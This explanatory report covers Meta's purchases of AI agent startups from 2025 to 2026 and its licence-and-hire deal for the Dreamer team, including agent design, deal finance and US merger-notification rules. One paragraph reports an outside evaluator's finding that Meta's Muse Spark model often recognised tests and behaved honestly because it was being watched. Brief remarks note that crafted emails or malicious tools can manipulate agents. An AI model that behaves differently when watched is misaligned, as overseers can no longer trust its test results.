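# Meta's hiring of the Dreamer team and its purchases of AI agent startups, December 2025 to December 2026

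## Why Meta was buying AI agent startups

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Meta made at least five deals for startups working on AI agents, which are software that uses a language model to carry out tasks of several steps, such as booking a trip or clearing an inbox. It bought some startups outright and mainly hired the staff of others. In March 2026 it hired the whole team of Dreamer, whose product let people build their own agents, and licensed its technology, but the company continued to exist. Six months later Meta introduced Muse, its own personal agent, which works for one consumer, has access to that person's accounts and stores a memory of their goals.

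For most of this period, Meta was also rebuilding its AI research after one of its language models disappointed users and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. That rebuilding and the way agents are put together both help explain the deals.

### From chatbot to agent

If an airline cancels your flight, a chatbot can explain the refund rules, list later departures or draft a complaint, but an agent can rebook you. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent by a loop in which the system takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences, and repeats until it reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. Each step depends on how the last one turned out, so if the six o'clock flight is full, the agent has to register that and try the eight o'clock.

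Agents have no standard design, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a common core: a language model, written instructions that define the agent's purpose, a memory, and a set of tools. The paper's example is booking a flight, and rebooking one works in much the same way. The model reads the request and drafts a plan to find the old booking, search for later flights, pay any difference in fare, and confirm. A model on its own can only produce text, so it needs tools, which are connections to other software such as the airline's reservation system, an email account or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the program around it passes the request on. Memory supplies the traveller's name, date of birth and perhaps seat preference, so the agent doesn't have to ask every time.

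The agent also needs a place to run. An airline may take an hour to confirm a change, and a task that depends on an open phone app can stop when the phone goes to sleep. One solution is to give each user's agent a virtual machine, a software-defined computer in a data centre. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Meta chose this design for Muse.

Agents also need permissions, the rules on what they may read and do, and the methods that phones use suit them badly. A phone app can ask for access when the user installs it, because its makers know in advance what data it will need. An agent often works that out only in the middle of a task. It could ask at every step, but as Wu and colleagues point out, constant interruptions would defeat the purpose of automation. If permissions are loose, a faulty or malicious booking tool might request a passport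 number for a domestic flight, which doesn't require one, and the model might supply it.

Wu and colleagues studied 205 participants, who often gave an imagined assistant too much access or too little. The researchers used the answers to build a system that predicts whether a given user would agree to share a given piece of data. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, which is respectable but leaves about one in seven wrong, including some about credit cards.

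Of these parts, only the model requires the computing clusters and research staff of a large AI laboratory. A small company can rent a model and build the tools, memory, permissions and product around it, which is roughly what agent startups do. Buying such startups could therefore give Meta much of what an agent needs, but not a competitive model, and Meta was struggling with its models in 2025.

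### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

Meta's earlier language models, the Llama series, had open weights, so anyone could download, run and modify them for free. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was "widely panned as a dud", according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its published benchmark scores, and the version most people could use performed less well.

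Zuckerberg began asking people for advice that same month, including Alexandr Wang, the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which labels the data other companies use to train their models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts the story as the two men told it on a podcast in October 2026. Two days after their call, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first principle was that Meta needed only a small number of very good people working close together, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was unhappy with where Llama 4 was heading, and he was ready to rebuild the team.

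In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta as its first chief AI officer. Paying that much without getting voting control makes more sense if Meta was trying to hire Wang. The deal was largely an acqui-hire, meaning a deal made mainly for a startup's staff, although Meta also got a large stake in a working business. Less than a year later Meta hired the Dreamer team, again without taking over the startup.

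Wang's new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), dates from June 30, 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, it combined Meta's existing teams for foundation models and AI products, its older research group FAIR, and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. In a memo to staff, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave the aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence has no agreed definition, though people mostly use it for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. "Personal" suggests a product for individual consumers. Goldman also noted the risk of putting Wang, who is not a computer scientist, in charge of a great many people who are.

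Nat Friedman joined at the same time to lead MSL in partnership with Wang. Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Wang later divided MSL into four teams, with Friedman reporting to him, according to a memo described by The American Bazaar. At least formally, a consumer agent falls within Friedman's part of the organisation.

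### Hiring for agents before the model was ready

When the Dreamer team arrived in March 2026, MSL was almost nine months old and had not released a general-purpose language model of its own. It had released other work under its name, including *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a model that finds, outlines and tracks objects in pictures and video when a user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". A model of this kind cannot plan a journey or write to an airline.

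On March 12, Reuters relayed a New York Times report that Meta had delayed a language model code-named Avocado from March to at least May. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Avocado's performance fell between that of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model trailed the leading models in reasoning, programming and writing in internal tests, and Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but had not reached a decision. That same month, Meta took on two teams of people who worked on agents.

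MSL released its first language model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. If this was Avocado under another name, it was a few weeks late. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as the first of a family of models and the product of a complete overhaul, which included nine months rebuilding the methods for the first and largest stage of training. Meta said Muse Spark could match its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. The model reasons step by step before answering, and it can use tools and coordinate several agents at once. Unlike the Llama models, it was not available for anyone to download.

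Muse Spark made Meta a serious competitor again, but not the leader. Kahn reports that it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, against 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat them all on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical questions. These were Meta's own figures, and after Llama 4, Kahn understandably cautioned that they would have to hold up in independent tests.

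Meta admitted in its announcement that its performance still fell short in "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". Long-horizon tasks take many steps, and a small mistake early on can spoil everything after it. A personal agent is supposed to manage both shorter ones, such as rebooking a flight, and longer ones, such as running somebody's correspondence for a month.

The announcement also reported a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This makes such an agent harder to check, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in a user's email account if the model can tell the two apart. Meta's own follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour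 in a small share of behavioural tests, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities, and the company went ahead with the release.

In its third-quarter 2026 results, Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder, which it released that October, "our first frontier model", meaning one at the leading edge of the field. By that account, Meta made most of its agent deals before it had such a model.

### The money

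Meta's capital expenditure, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and the machines inside them, was $72.2 billion in 2025. On January 28, 2026, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 and attributed the growth to MSL and its core business (Meta, 2026). By July it expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion (Meta, 2026). In its latest revision, on October 21, it raised the lower end again, to $135 billion, the top of its January range, and kept the upper end at $145 billion (Gerut, 2026).

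Zuckerberg has been frank about how much of this was a gamble. In the podcast interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to commit, by his offhand estimate, $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models. Wang remembered Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly taking him aside around that time to stress that the model had to work. The strain has since shown in Meta's accounts. Gerut reported that the company's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

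The agent startups were cheap next to these sums. Manus, the most expensive of them whose price is known, cost a little over $2 billion, about 1.5% of the midpoint of the October range. Meta accounts for company purchases separately, and that spending had grown too. It spent $4.2 billion on businesses and intangible assets in 2025, up from $270 million the year before, with $3.4 billion of that in the last three months of the year. With this budget, Meta could still afford to buy a startup for its people and lose the product, or to buy one whose product might turn out to be a fad.

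### The deals and the reasons for them

The main agent deals, in order of date:

- **December 2025:** Manus, maker of a general-purpose agent, in a purchase that China later ordered Meta to reverse.
- **March 2026:** Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
- **March 2026:** Dreamer, whose team Meta hired and whose technology it licensed.
- **June 2026:** Virtue AI, an agent-security startup whose founders Meta hired.
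- **November 2026:** Conductor, an app that runs several coding agents in parallel.

The June date is when Hale (2026) reported, in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, that Meta had appointed Dawn Song, one of Virtue AI's founders, as vice-president of AI research. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* that Conductor went to MSL.

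Meta's leaders gave some of their reasons publicly or in notes to staff. When Wang announced the Dreamer hire internally, he wrote that Meta was building "truly personalised and always-on" agents that would work across its apps and wearable devices, according to The Star's *Meta hires Dreamer’s founders in latest bet*. Zuckerberg had told investors in January that agents were improving profoundly and that Meta's engineers already used them for coding.

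AI companies were also clearly competing for the same people. OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger in February 2026, Cyprus Mail reported. Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a personal agent that users control through chat apps. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that before Meta had Muse working, he had OpenClaw coach him in mixed martial arts using cameras in his gym.

Meta may also have made the deals to make up for a late model, though this is an inference. The timing gives it some support, since the Manus, Moltbook and Dreamer deals all came before Muse Spark. But Meta kept making deals afterwards, and it bought Conductor a few weeks after releasing Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models from end to end to be good personal agents, which suggests another motive. If it does, people who have seen agents fail for users could help improve the model as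 well as the product. Meta may have had both motives.

Rivos and Limitless often appear in the same lists of Meta's AI purchases, but neither made AI agents. Rivos designs chips, which fits Meta's plans to make its own processors. Those processors would support agents no more directly than they would support ad ranking. Limitless is a closer case. It sold a small wearable device that records its owner's conversations and turns them into searchable notes. Such a record would be useful as part of an agent's memory, but the device could not act on what it recorded, for example by booking a flight its owner had discussed.

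## What Dreamer built

Dreamer started in 2024 as /dev/agents. It had well-known founders and plenty of money, but no public product for more than a year. The original name is a programmers' joke. On Unix and similar systems, the /dev directory holds files that represent hardware, and Stripe, the payments company that chief executive David Singleton had just left, had started as /dev/payments.

### Founders and funding

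The company announced itself and a $56 million seed round on November 26, 2024. Index Ventures led the round with CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund. According to SiliconANGLE's *New startup named /dev/agents led by Ex-Google, Meta tech leaders raises $56M* (2024), the individual investors included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang. Wang was running Scale AI at the time, and his division at Meta hired the team sixteen months later.

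Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the deal who valued the company at $500 million, according to MediaPost's *Alphabet, VC Lead Startup Investment Designing AI Agent To Work With Humans*. If that figure includes the new money, the investors got about 11% of a company that had nothing to sell yet. They were mostly betting on the founders. *The Operating System for AI Agents*, the announcement by lead investor Index Ventures, contains much more about Singleton than about the product.

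Singleton ran Android Wear, Google's smartwatch software, before becoming Stripe's chief technology officer in 2018. Hugo Barra worked with him on Google's early mobile products, then led the phone maker Xiaomi's expansion abroad before Zuckerberg recruited him to run virtual reality at Meta. Nicholas Jitkoff led design for Chrome OS at Google and later held design jobs at Dropbox, Meta and Figma. Ficus Kirkpatrick was on Android's founding team and had also been a vice-president at Meta.

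Kirkpatrick was certainly a co-founder at the start, though some later accounts leave him out. Singleton's LinkedIn announcement, which MediaPost quotes, lists Kirkpatrick with Barra and Jitkoff, and SiliconANGLE gives his title as chief technology officer. By March 2026 Singleton was calling Jitkoff "our other co-founder", which is consistent with Kirkpatrick having left but is weak evidence of it.

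Pitching the company in 2024, Singleton told SiliconANGLE that anyone could build an AI demonstration in hours, but that building an agent consumers would trust with a credit card was "nearly impossible". He thought developers needed a common platform that handled the hard parts, as Android had for people writing phone apps. The company planned to build it in the cloud so that the same agents could run on any device.

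In that plan, developers would make the agents and consumers would use them. By the time the beta opened in February 2026, under the name Dreamer, the company was inviting consumers to make agents too. Singleton's usual example was his sister, who is very smart but not at all technical, and who has plenty of problems that good software could solve but no way to start building it.

### An operating system for agents

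The fullest account of the product is Latent Space's *Dreamer* (2026), an hour-long interview with Singleton published on March 20, three days before the Meta deal became public. Singleton described the company's plans as if it would stay independent, which he may still have expected. The interview gives a clear and detailed description of how the product's parts fit together, but the remarks about how well they worked need more caution because Singleton was a founder showing his own product to a friendly host.

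Singleton said his team had ended up building something like an operating system. On an ordinary computer, people open programs by clicking in a graphical interface. Those programs can't read the disk or use the network by themselves. They send a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which checks that the program has permission and then carries out the request. The kernel relies on device drivers, small pieces of software that each operate one kind of hardware, such as a printer.

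Dreamer's graphical interface was a website with a companion phone app. Each user had a dashboard with small panels for their installed apps and a feed where agents reported on their background work.

Dreamer's agents were the equivalent of programs. Some looked like ordinary apps, with buttons and pages, while others stayed in the background until an event triggered them, such as an email that matched a filter. Its tools were like device drivers in that each handled a single service, such as Gmail or a feed of football scores, so that people making agents didn't have to work out how that service behaved.

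The Sidekick was the kernel, and it was also the assistant that users talked to and that wrote their agents. Users could give it a name and a personality. It first talked with new users about what they cared about, then built up a memory of each user over time, which the agents could draw on. For example, Singleton's weekend planner suggested a St Patrick's Day parade because his profile recorded that he was Irish.

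The team had first stored such facts in a vector database, which represents text as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. The database worked, but Singleton said it was much more complicated than the job required, and the team replaced it.

The Sidekick also controlled what passed between agents, which could not contact each other directly. When one agent needed something from another, it sent a request to the Sidekick, which checked it against what the user had allowed.

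Singleton told Latent Space about a user who had built two apps, one for his to-do list and one for tracking job candidates. The user promised in a meeting to introduce somebody to a candidate. Granola, a note-taking service he had connected the day before, recorded the promise, and it appeared on his to-do list. The to-do app then had the recruiting agent make the introduction.

The Sidekick acted as a go-between, so the to-do app could request an introduction without seeing the list of candidates. Otherwise, the app would have needed its own access to the candidates' records and to whatever the recruiting agent used to send messages. Without a go-between, a person with ten agents that work together could soon have ten agents that can each read nearly everything. Singleton argued that homemade apps without such a core would "grab all your data willy-nilly" and still be unable to work together.

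It is unclear how much protection this gave. An ordinary kernel applies fixed rules, so the same program asking for the same file always gets the same answer. Singleton said the Sidekick also made sure that whatever was going on fitted the user's interests. That takes judgement, and language models sometimes get it wrong, as Wu and colleagues found with their permission system. A cleverly written email can also change what a language model does, but not a kernel's rules. Singleton said the arrangement was "working very well", but he gave no error rate and did not say how much of the checking was done by ordinary code.

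### From a request to a working app

Singleton's main demonstration was a conference app. Organisers usually pay an agency to make one, he said, and the result is expensive, seldom good, and useless once the conference ends. He made his own for AI Engineer, which his interviewer helps to run. The organisers had already published the session list in a format that software can read easily.

He opened Dreamer's Agent Studio and typed a request for an agent called AI Engineer Schedule Planner to build a custom schedule for the conference, including where to find the session data. The Sidekick started with a plan, checking the agents and tools he already had to see whether it could get the data and do what he wanted. If a necessary tool had been missing, it would have said so and refused.

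It then wrote the code, by default in TypeScript, a programming language that lets a computer catch many mistakes before the program runs. It tested the result, fixed what was broken and tested again. The user could read the technical logs, or hide them and read a running account in plain English, written in the Sidekick's personality.

A first build often took 10 to 15 minutes, which Singleton admitted was slower than on some other platforms. He said the result worked "most of the time". This build worked after a single request, and he then asked for smaller changes, such as a logo at the top. He estimated that he spent 25 minutes on it in total, spread over a couple of hours between meetings.

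The finished app let Singleton search for speakers, add their sessions to his schedule and automatically fill the gaps in it. The Sidekick had sorted the sessions into themes, and he picked agents, code generation and reasoning. For every time slot, the app then sent a separate request to a language model to choose the session that suited him best, based on his stated interests and the Sidekick's memory of him. He expected this to take 30 or 40 seconds.

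Dreamer did not train its own models. It tested other companies' models and chose one for each job. In this case it chose Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and faster models.

Dreamer created a separate database for each app and ran it on its own systems. If several people used the same app, the database recorded which entries belonged to each person, so a colleague who opened Singleton's planner would see her own schedule and not his, unless he had chosen to make the data public. Dreamer also handled sign-in and access to the models. A chatbot can write the code for a to-do list in a minute, but without a service like Dreamer, somebody then has to find a place to run it, set up a database and obtain the passwords that let it use other services. A person like Singleton's sister would probably give up at that point.

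Singleton published the planner in Dreamer's gallery, where other users could take a copy and tell the Sidekick how to change it, which Dreamer called remixing. Programmers could also download the code and edit it with their own software. The Sidekick built apps with the same typed commands that Dreamer gave programmers.

Other agents needed no attention once they were running. Singleton had installed one from the gallery, Calendar Hero, that looked up the people he was about to meet for the first time and turned the day's appointments into a short podcast. It appeared in Apple Podcasts each morning, and he listened on the drive to work. Users could talk to the Sidekick in the Dreamer app, but the team had found it very effective to deliver results to apps people already used.

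When a job needed more than a fixed program, an app could start a temporary agent, which Dreamer called a Sidekick task. The agent could use the platform's tools and the public web to research a person or attempt an item on a to-do list. Each task ran in its own virtual machine, much as each user's agent does in Muse.

### Paying people to make tools

Agents could do only what their tools allowed, so Dreamer built a good supply of tools before it opened the beta. Early testers kept wanting sports apps, so the company arranged live data feeds for Formula One, baseball and American football so that nobody had to copy scores from websites. For general jobs such as translation, it promised to keep the tool's interface the same while replacing the model behind it whenever a better model came along. Existing agents would then keep working and might translate better.

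Outside programmers could also add tools after the company reviewed them. One made Ski Bum, which reports snow conditions at ski resorts. Another made Attain Finance, which reads a user's bank data. It went through a detailed security review before it was added. Its maker also built an agent to go with it, which gave him advice on his spending.

On the podcast, Singleton announced that Dreamer would pay toolmakers in proportion to how much agents used their tools. A few tools also charged users. Parallel Web Systems' research tool, which is expensive to run, charged for each use after a free trial. People who made agents could not yet earn money from their use, though Singleton said the company was considering how they might.

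The model for this was Android's app store, where, in his view, outside developers had given users far more than Google could have made alone. But such a store is hard to start. Users come for good agents, good agents need good tools, and programmers have little reason to make tools until there are users. Payments based on use can't have been worth much in a beta this small, so Dreamer added money of its own. It offered $10,000 for the best new tool by mid-April and planned to pay a few "builders in residence" to make agents alongside its staff. These are sensible ways to start a marketplace, but they make it hard to tell how many people would have contributed without them. The contest still had about three weeks to run when the Meta deal became public.

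### Do people want to make their own software?

Dreamer bet that many people who can't program would like to make software if the obstacles were removed. PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents* reports that, after about a month, the company said thousands of people had used the beta and had built thousands of agents for purposes such as managing email, learning and reaching health goals. The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* attributes the user figure to Singleton.

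That is a respectable start for a team of about 17, but the count is the company's own and very loose. It also doesn't show how many people kept using what they made. Singleton said in the interview that the gallery held hundreds of agents, so if people had built thousands, they kept most of them private. This would be expected if the agents were personal tools, but also if they were experiments that people tried once and forgot.

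Dreamer's beta users were not a representative sample of the public. The company had a long waiting list, used one of its agents to research everyone who joined it, and first let in people who would build things and give feedback. The beta could therefore show that some people want to build things and can learn to use the product, but not how common they are.

The launch drew little attention on Product Hunt, a site where technology enthusiasts vote on new products. hunted.space (2026), which tracks those launches, records 140 votes, four comments and seventh place for the day. One user there, who described themselves as non-technical, asked how steep the learning curve was.

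The demand plausibly still exists, because plenty of software would be useful to so few people, or for so short a time, that no company will make it. For a ski trip to Big Sky, a resort in Montana, Singleton built an app that showed his friends which lifts were open, the weekend's forecast, where they were staying and a friend's restaurant tips. It also worked out who owed whom money at the end. Nobody could sell that app, but if it takes half an hour to make, it may well be worth making for a single weekend.

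People outside Dreamer have had similar experiences with other products. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* describes how a technology columnist made several personal tools with AI, including one for daily briefings, and found them easy to create and useful enough to keep. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code. The newsletter Ben's Bites, whose author admires the Dreamer team, describes an agent that the author built without writing any code. It reads the author's email and checks the calendar day and night.

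But these people follow AI for a living and were happy to work in a terminal, the text-only window that programmers use. Singleton is even less typical. He used to be Stripe's chief technology officer, so we can't infer much from his 25 minutes about how long his sister would need. He knew that the conference had published its sessions as structured data, and he told the Sidekick where to find it. Someone who had never heard of such a file might have spent the same time on a request too vague to produce a well-defined app.

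Even a clear request can contain a mistake. Lauren Goode, a writer for Wired, spent a day vibe coding at the software company Notion and tried to make a to-do feature that would avoid duplicate items. It produced endless duplicates because her logic was wrong, as she explains in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, and Dreamer's Sidekick tested its own work, which probably caught many such errors. Testing would help less if the user had not decided what counts as a duplicate.

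Professionals ran into the same difficulty on Dreamer. Before the beta, the company worked with a design agency, Aerolab, on the first set of apps. Barra asked for something like the early Super Nintendo games, which set the standard for those that followed. Aerolab's account, *Designing what infinite possibilities look like*, says that the hard part was deciding how each app should choose what to show, when and why, not designing the interface. Working prototypes took two or three days, but seven apps took three months. Although the agency was aiming much higher than someone who wants a packing list, Dreamer expected ordinary people to want apps like a news briefing that uses their calendar, and the designers' first attempt at one worked but felt flat.

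It seems easier to believe a more modest version of the claim, that people want software that fits them and will happily adjust something another person made. Singleton's account tends to support this. He said his sister would start by picking apps from the gallery, and on the ski trip one person built the app while their friends opened a link without having a Dreamer account. If most people are like those friends, Dreamer would have needed a fairly small number of keen builders and a good way to distribute their apps, which is roughly how app stores already work.

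The beta was too short to settle the matter. That would require knowing how many people with no programming experience were still using agents they had made three months earlier, and Dreamer had been open for only about a month when its team left for Meta.

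## How Meta hired the Dreamer team without buying the company

Singleton demonstrated Dreamer to Zuckerberg and Friedman early in 2026, and by his account they agreed almost at once. PYMNTS quotes the team as saying "we see the same future", one in which billions of people can create software. Wang had already invested in the company in 2024, and the team credited him with helping "from the very beginning".

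The company gave no date for the meeting, but Meta and Dreamer were probably already talking when Singleton promised on the podcast to pay toolmakers. The hosts wrote in Latent.Space's *Dreamer joins Meta Superintelligence Labs* that they had recorded the interview 11 days before the news, which is very little time to agree on jobs for a whole company, a technology licence and a payment to investors. Singleton may not have known during the interview how the talks would end.

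Wang announced the hiring to Meta's staff on the morning of Monday, March 23, in an internal post that Bloomberg reviewed (*Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer*, 2026). "Our conviction in agents is stronger than ever," he wrote. The team would join MSL and work on agents and related projects. Barra, who had left Meta in 2021, was one of three founders coming, along with Singleton and Jitkoff. News accounts of the post don't mention Kirkpatrick, which makes it a little more likely that he had already left.

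### A licence after all

The first reports misstated an important term of the deal, or at least worded it badly. At 4:09 that afternoon, New York time, *Meta Hires Ex-Google, Ex-Stripe Dreamer Team Sans Tech For Superintelligence Push* (Suresh, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the deal did not include Dreamer's technology. Bloomberg's source was a person familiar with the matter.

The reporting had reversed by evening. Bloomberg published its third update at 7:03, and an hour later SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that Meta would get a non-exclusive licence to the technology and that Dreamer would remain a separate legal entity. Dreamer also said in a statement that it was licensing its technology to Meta. The later version should stand, because Dreamer owned the technology and is a much better source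 on this point than an early report from an unnamed person.

The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. Under a non-exclusive licence, Meta can use the technology, but Dreamer still owns it and can license it to others. A source who told a reporter that Meta wasn't getting the technology may have meant that Meta wasn't buying it. This is a guess, but it would explain why one news organisation reported both versions within a few hours.

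A technology licence might have allowed Singleton's team to bring the Sidekick to Meta, where they would otherwise have had to start again and avoid reproducing code that belonged to their old company. Such a licence can cover a complete working platform or amount to little more than a promise not to sue. How much the team could bring depends on terms that neither company has published.

### The people still using Dreamer

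Dreamer had thousands of beta users when its team left, and it's unclear what happened to them. PYMNTS, SiliconANGLE and The Star covered the hire but didn't report whether the service would stay open, who would run it, or whether toolmakers would still get the payments and the $10,000 prize Singleton had offered.

Because the agents ran on Dreamer's own systems, they would stop working if the service closed. A programmer could download the code and, with some work, move it elsewhere, but someone like Singleton's sister would lose her agents.

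Even if a company survives as a legal entity, someone has to pay for its service's computing, fix a tool when Gmail changes how it works, and take responsibility for the security of users' email and bank data. Dreamer could have hired new staff for this, or Meta could have lent back some of the old ones for a while. But it would have been odd for Meta to hire a whole team to build its agents and then leave them maintaining a small competing product.

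Users also had reason to ask about their data. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, points out that such deals sometimes include access to data as well as hiring and a technology licence. The reports on Dreamer mention technology but not data.

### Who gets paid, and for what

Deals of this type have several names. Lawyers often call them reverse acqui-hires, the hosts of Latent Space prefer "execuhire", and the technology trade group CCIA uses "hire-and-license-out" in its *Comments in Response to the FTC and DOJ Request for Information* (2026). "Licence-and-hire" is plainer and covers both parts of the deal.

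In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays a startup's shareholders for their shares and gets the whole company, including its contracts, debts and any lawsuits. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer makes separate payments to different people.

The buyer first offers jobs to the founders and whichever employees it wants. It pays them directly rather than through the startup, usually in salary, bonuses and shares that they earn over several years.

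The buyer also pays the startup a licence fee. The startup now has cash and few employees. Its directors can use the cash to settle debts and then pay the shareholders, for instance by buying back their shares. Founders may therefore be paid both as new employees of the buyer and as shareholders of the company they left.

The startup keeps its code, patents, name and customers, along with any staff the buyer didn't want and any cash it hasn't paid out. The law firm Torys describes what is left as "effectively a shell company" in *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Dreamer probably fits that description, since its entire team moved.

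Shareholders can have less say in such a deal than in a sale, because nobody needs to buy their shares. Two former stockholders of the chip startup Groq have sued over a much larger deal, in which the chipmaker Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders. They allege that Groq's directors handed over the technology and the engineers without a stockholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. Dreamer's backers reportedly made a profit, which gives them less reason to object.

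Microsoft made the first well-known deal of this type in March 2024, when it hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Inflection found a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, and hired some of its researchers. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, but most of the staff stayed at Character.AI. In July 2025, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding startup Windsurf and to hire its chief executive and a small group of colleagues. Within days, another startup, Cognition, bought the remaining business, which still had paying customers and most of its employees.

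Meta's deal most resembles Microsoft's with Inflection, because both companies hired nearly the whole team. But Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and could pay for a second attempt, while Dreamer had a month-old beta and had lost the 17 or so people who understood it. Unlike at Windsurf, though, no large group of Dreamer employees learned from the news that their bosses had left without them.

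### What Meta may have paid

Neither company disclosed a price. The only clue comes from Bloomberg's source, who said in a report carried by The Star that Dreamer's investors would get back more than they had invested. Dreamer had raised $56 million, so if investors had paid in the full amount and it had raised nothing since, that would mean a total of more than $56 million.

Meta may have paid less than $56 million, because some of the money that went back to investors may have been their own. If each of Dreamer's 17 people cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the team would have cost about $11 million over the 16 months between the funding announcement and the deal. With another $5 million spent on computing and outside designers, Dreamer would still have had $40 million in the bank. A licence fee of just over $16 million would then have repaid the backers with a small profit. These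 are rough guesses, but a young company with a small team and a large seed round could easily have had most of its money left.

The total could also have been far higher because of how startups divide money among shareholders. Investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. With an ordinary preference, investors choose between getting their money back and taking a share of the total proportional to their ownership. With a "participating" preference, they get their money back and also take a proportional share of what is left.

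If the $500 million valuation included the new money, Dreamer's investors owned 11.2% of the company. The table shows what they would receive from three totals, assuming nobody else held preferred shares.

| Total paid to all shareholders | Investors receive (ordinary preference) | Investors receive (participating preference) |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $56.0 million | $56.4 million |
| $400 million | $56.0 million | $94.5 million |
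| $600 million | $67.2 million | $116.9 million |

Four of these six results fit the phrase "more than their investment," including one from a total of $60 million and another from a total of $600 million. Under the ordinary preference, investors would profit only if shareholders received more than $500 million in total. Dreamer's backers may therefore have done very well, held the more generous kind of share, or negotiated a special payment, but no public information shows which.

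The deal's cost also includes the pay packages, which an investor's return doesn't reflect. If Meta had given each of 17 people $5 million in shares, that would have cost $85 million, and founders with Singleton's and Barra's records could probably have asked for much more. The whole deal could have cost Meta less than $100 million or many times that.

### Wang's stake

Wang ran the division that hired the team. SiliconANGLE also describes him as an angel investor in the 2024 round, meaning he put his own money into the young company. If he still held his shares in March 2026, he was among the backers whom the deal repaid.

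The standard way for companies to handle this is to have the executive declare the stake and someone without one decide whether to do the deal and at what price. It is not publicly known whether Meta did so. A spokesperson declined to comment on the deal to Bloomberg, and the coverage does not give the size of Wang's stake or name the person who approved the terms.

Some facts are reassuring. Singleton publicly thanked Wang for his help, so neither man was hiding the connection, and Zuckerberg, Wang's boss, had seen the product himself. The sum at stake for Wang was probably small compared with what he gained when Meta invested in Scale AI. For example, an angel investor who put in $250,000 and made a 50% profit would have gained $125,000, which would give someone in Wang's position little reason to arrange a deal.

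Favouritism seems a more realistic worry than greed. Wang had known this team for well over a year and had already invested in it once, and plenty of other startups were making agents. An investor who thinks well of a company is badly placed to judge whether Meta should have hired another team or offered this one less, even if his opinion is right and he knows more about the company than anyone else involved.

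### When US regulators have to know

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing it, so that regulators can examine the merger while it is still easy to stop. The current threshold for most deals is $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys. It took effect on February 17, 2026, five weeks before Meta announced the Dreamer hire.

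Whether a deal must be reported depends on its type as well as its size. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the act covers purchases of voting shares, of assets and of stakes in businesses that aren't corporations. An employment contract is none of these. A non-exclusive licence generally isn't either, because the owner keeps the technology. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars on both without filing anything.

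This gap has limits. No court has settled whether a licence and a targeted hiring campaign together amount to buying "assets", and Goodwin expects the answer to depend on the facts of each deal. Companies are also not allowed to choose a structure to avoid notification, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Regulators can also investigate a deal that nobody had to report. In September 2024, for example, British regulators decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger they could review, and then cleared it.

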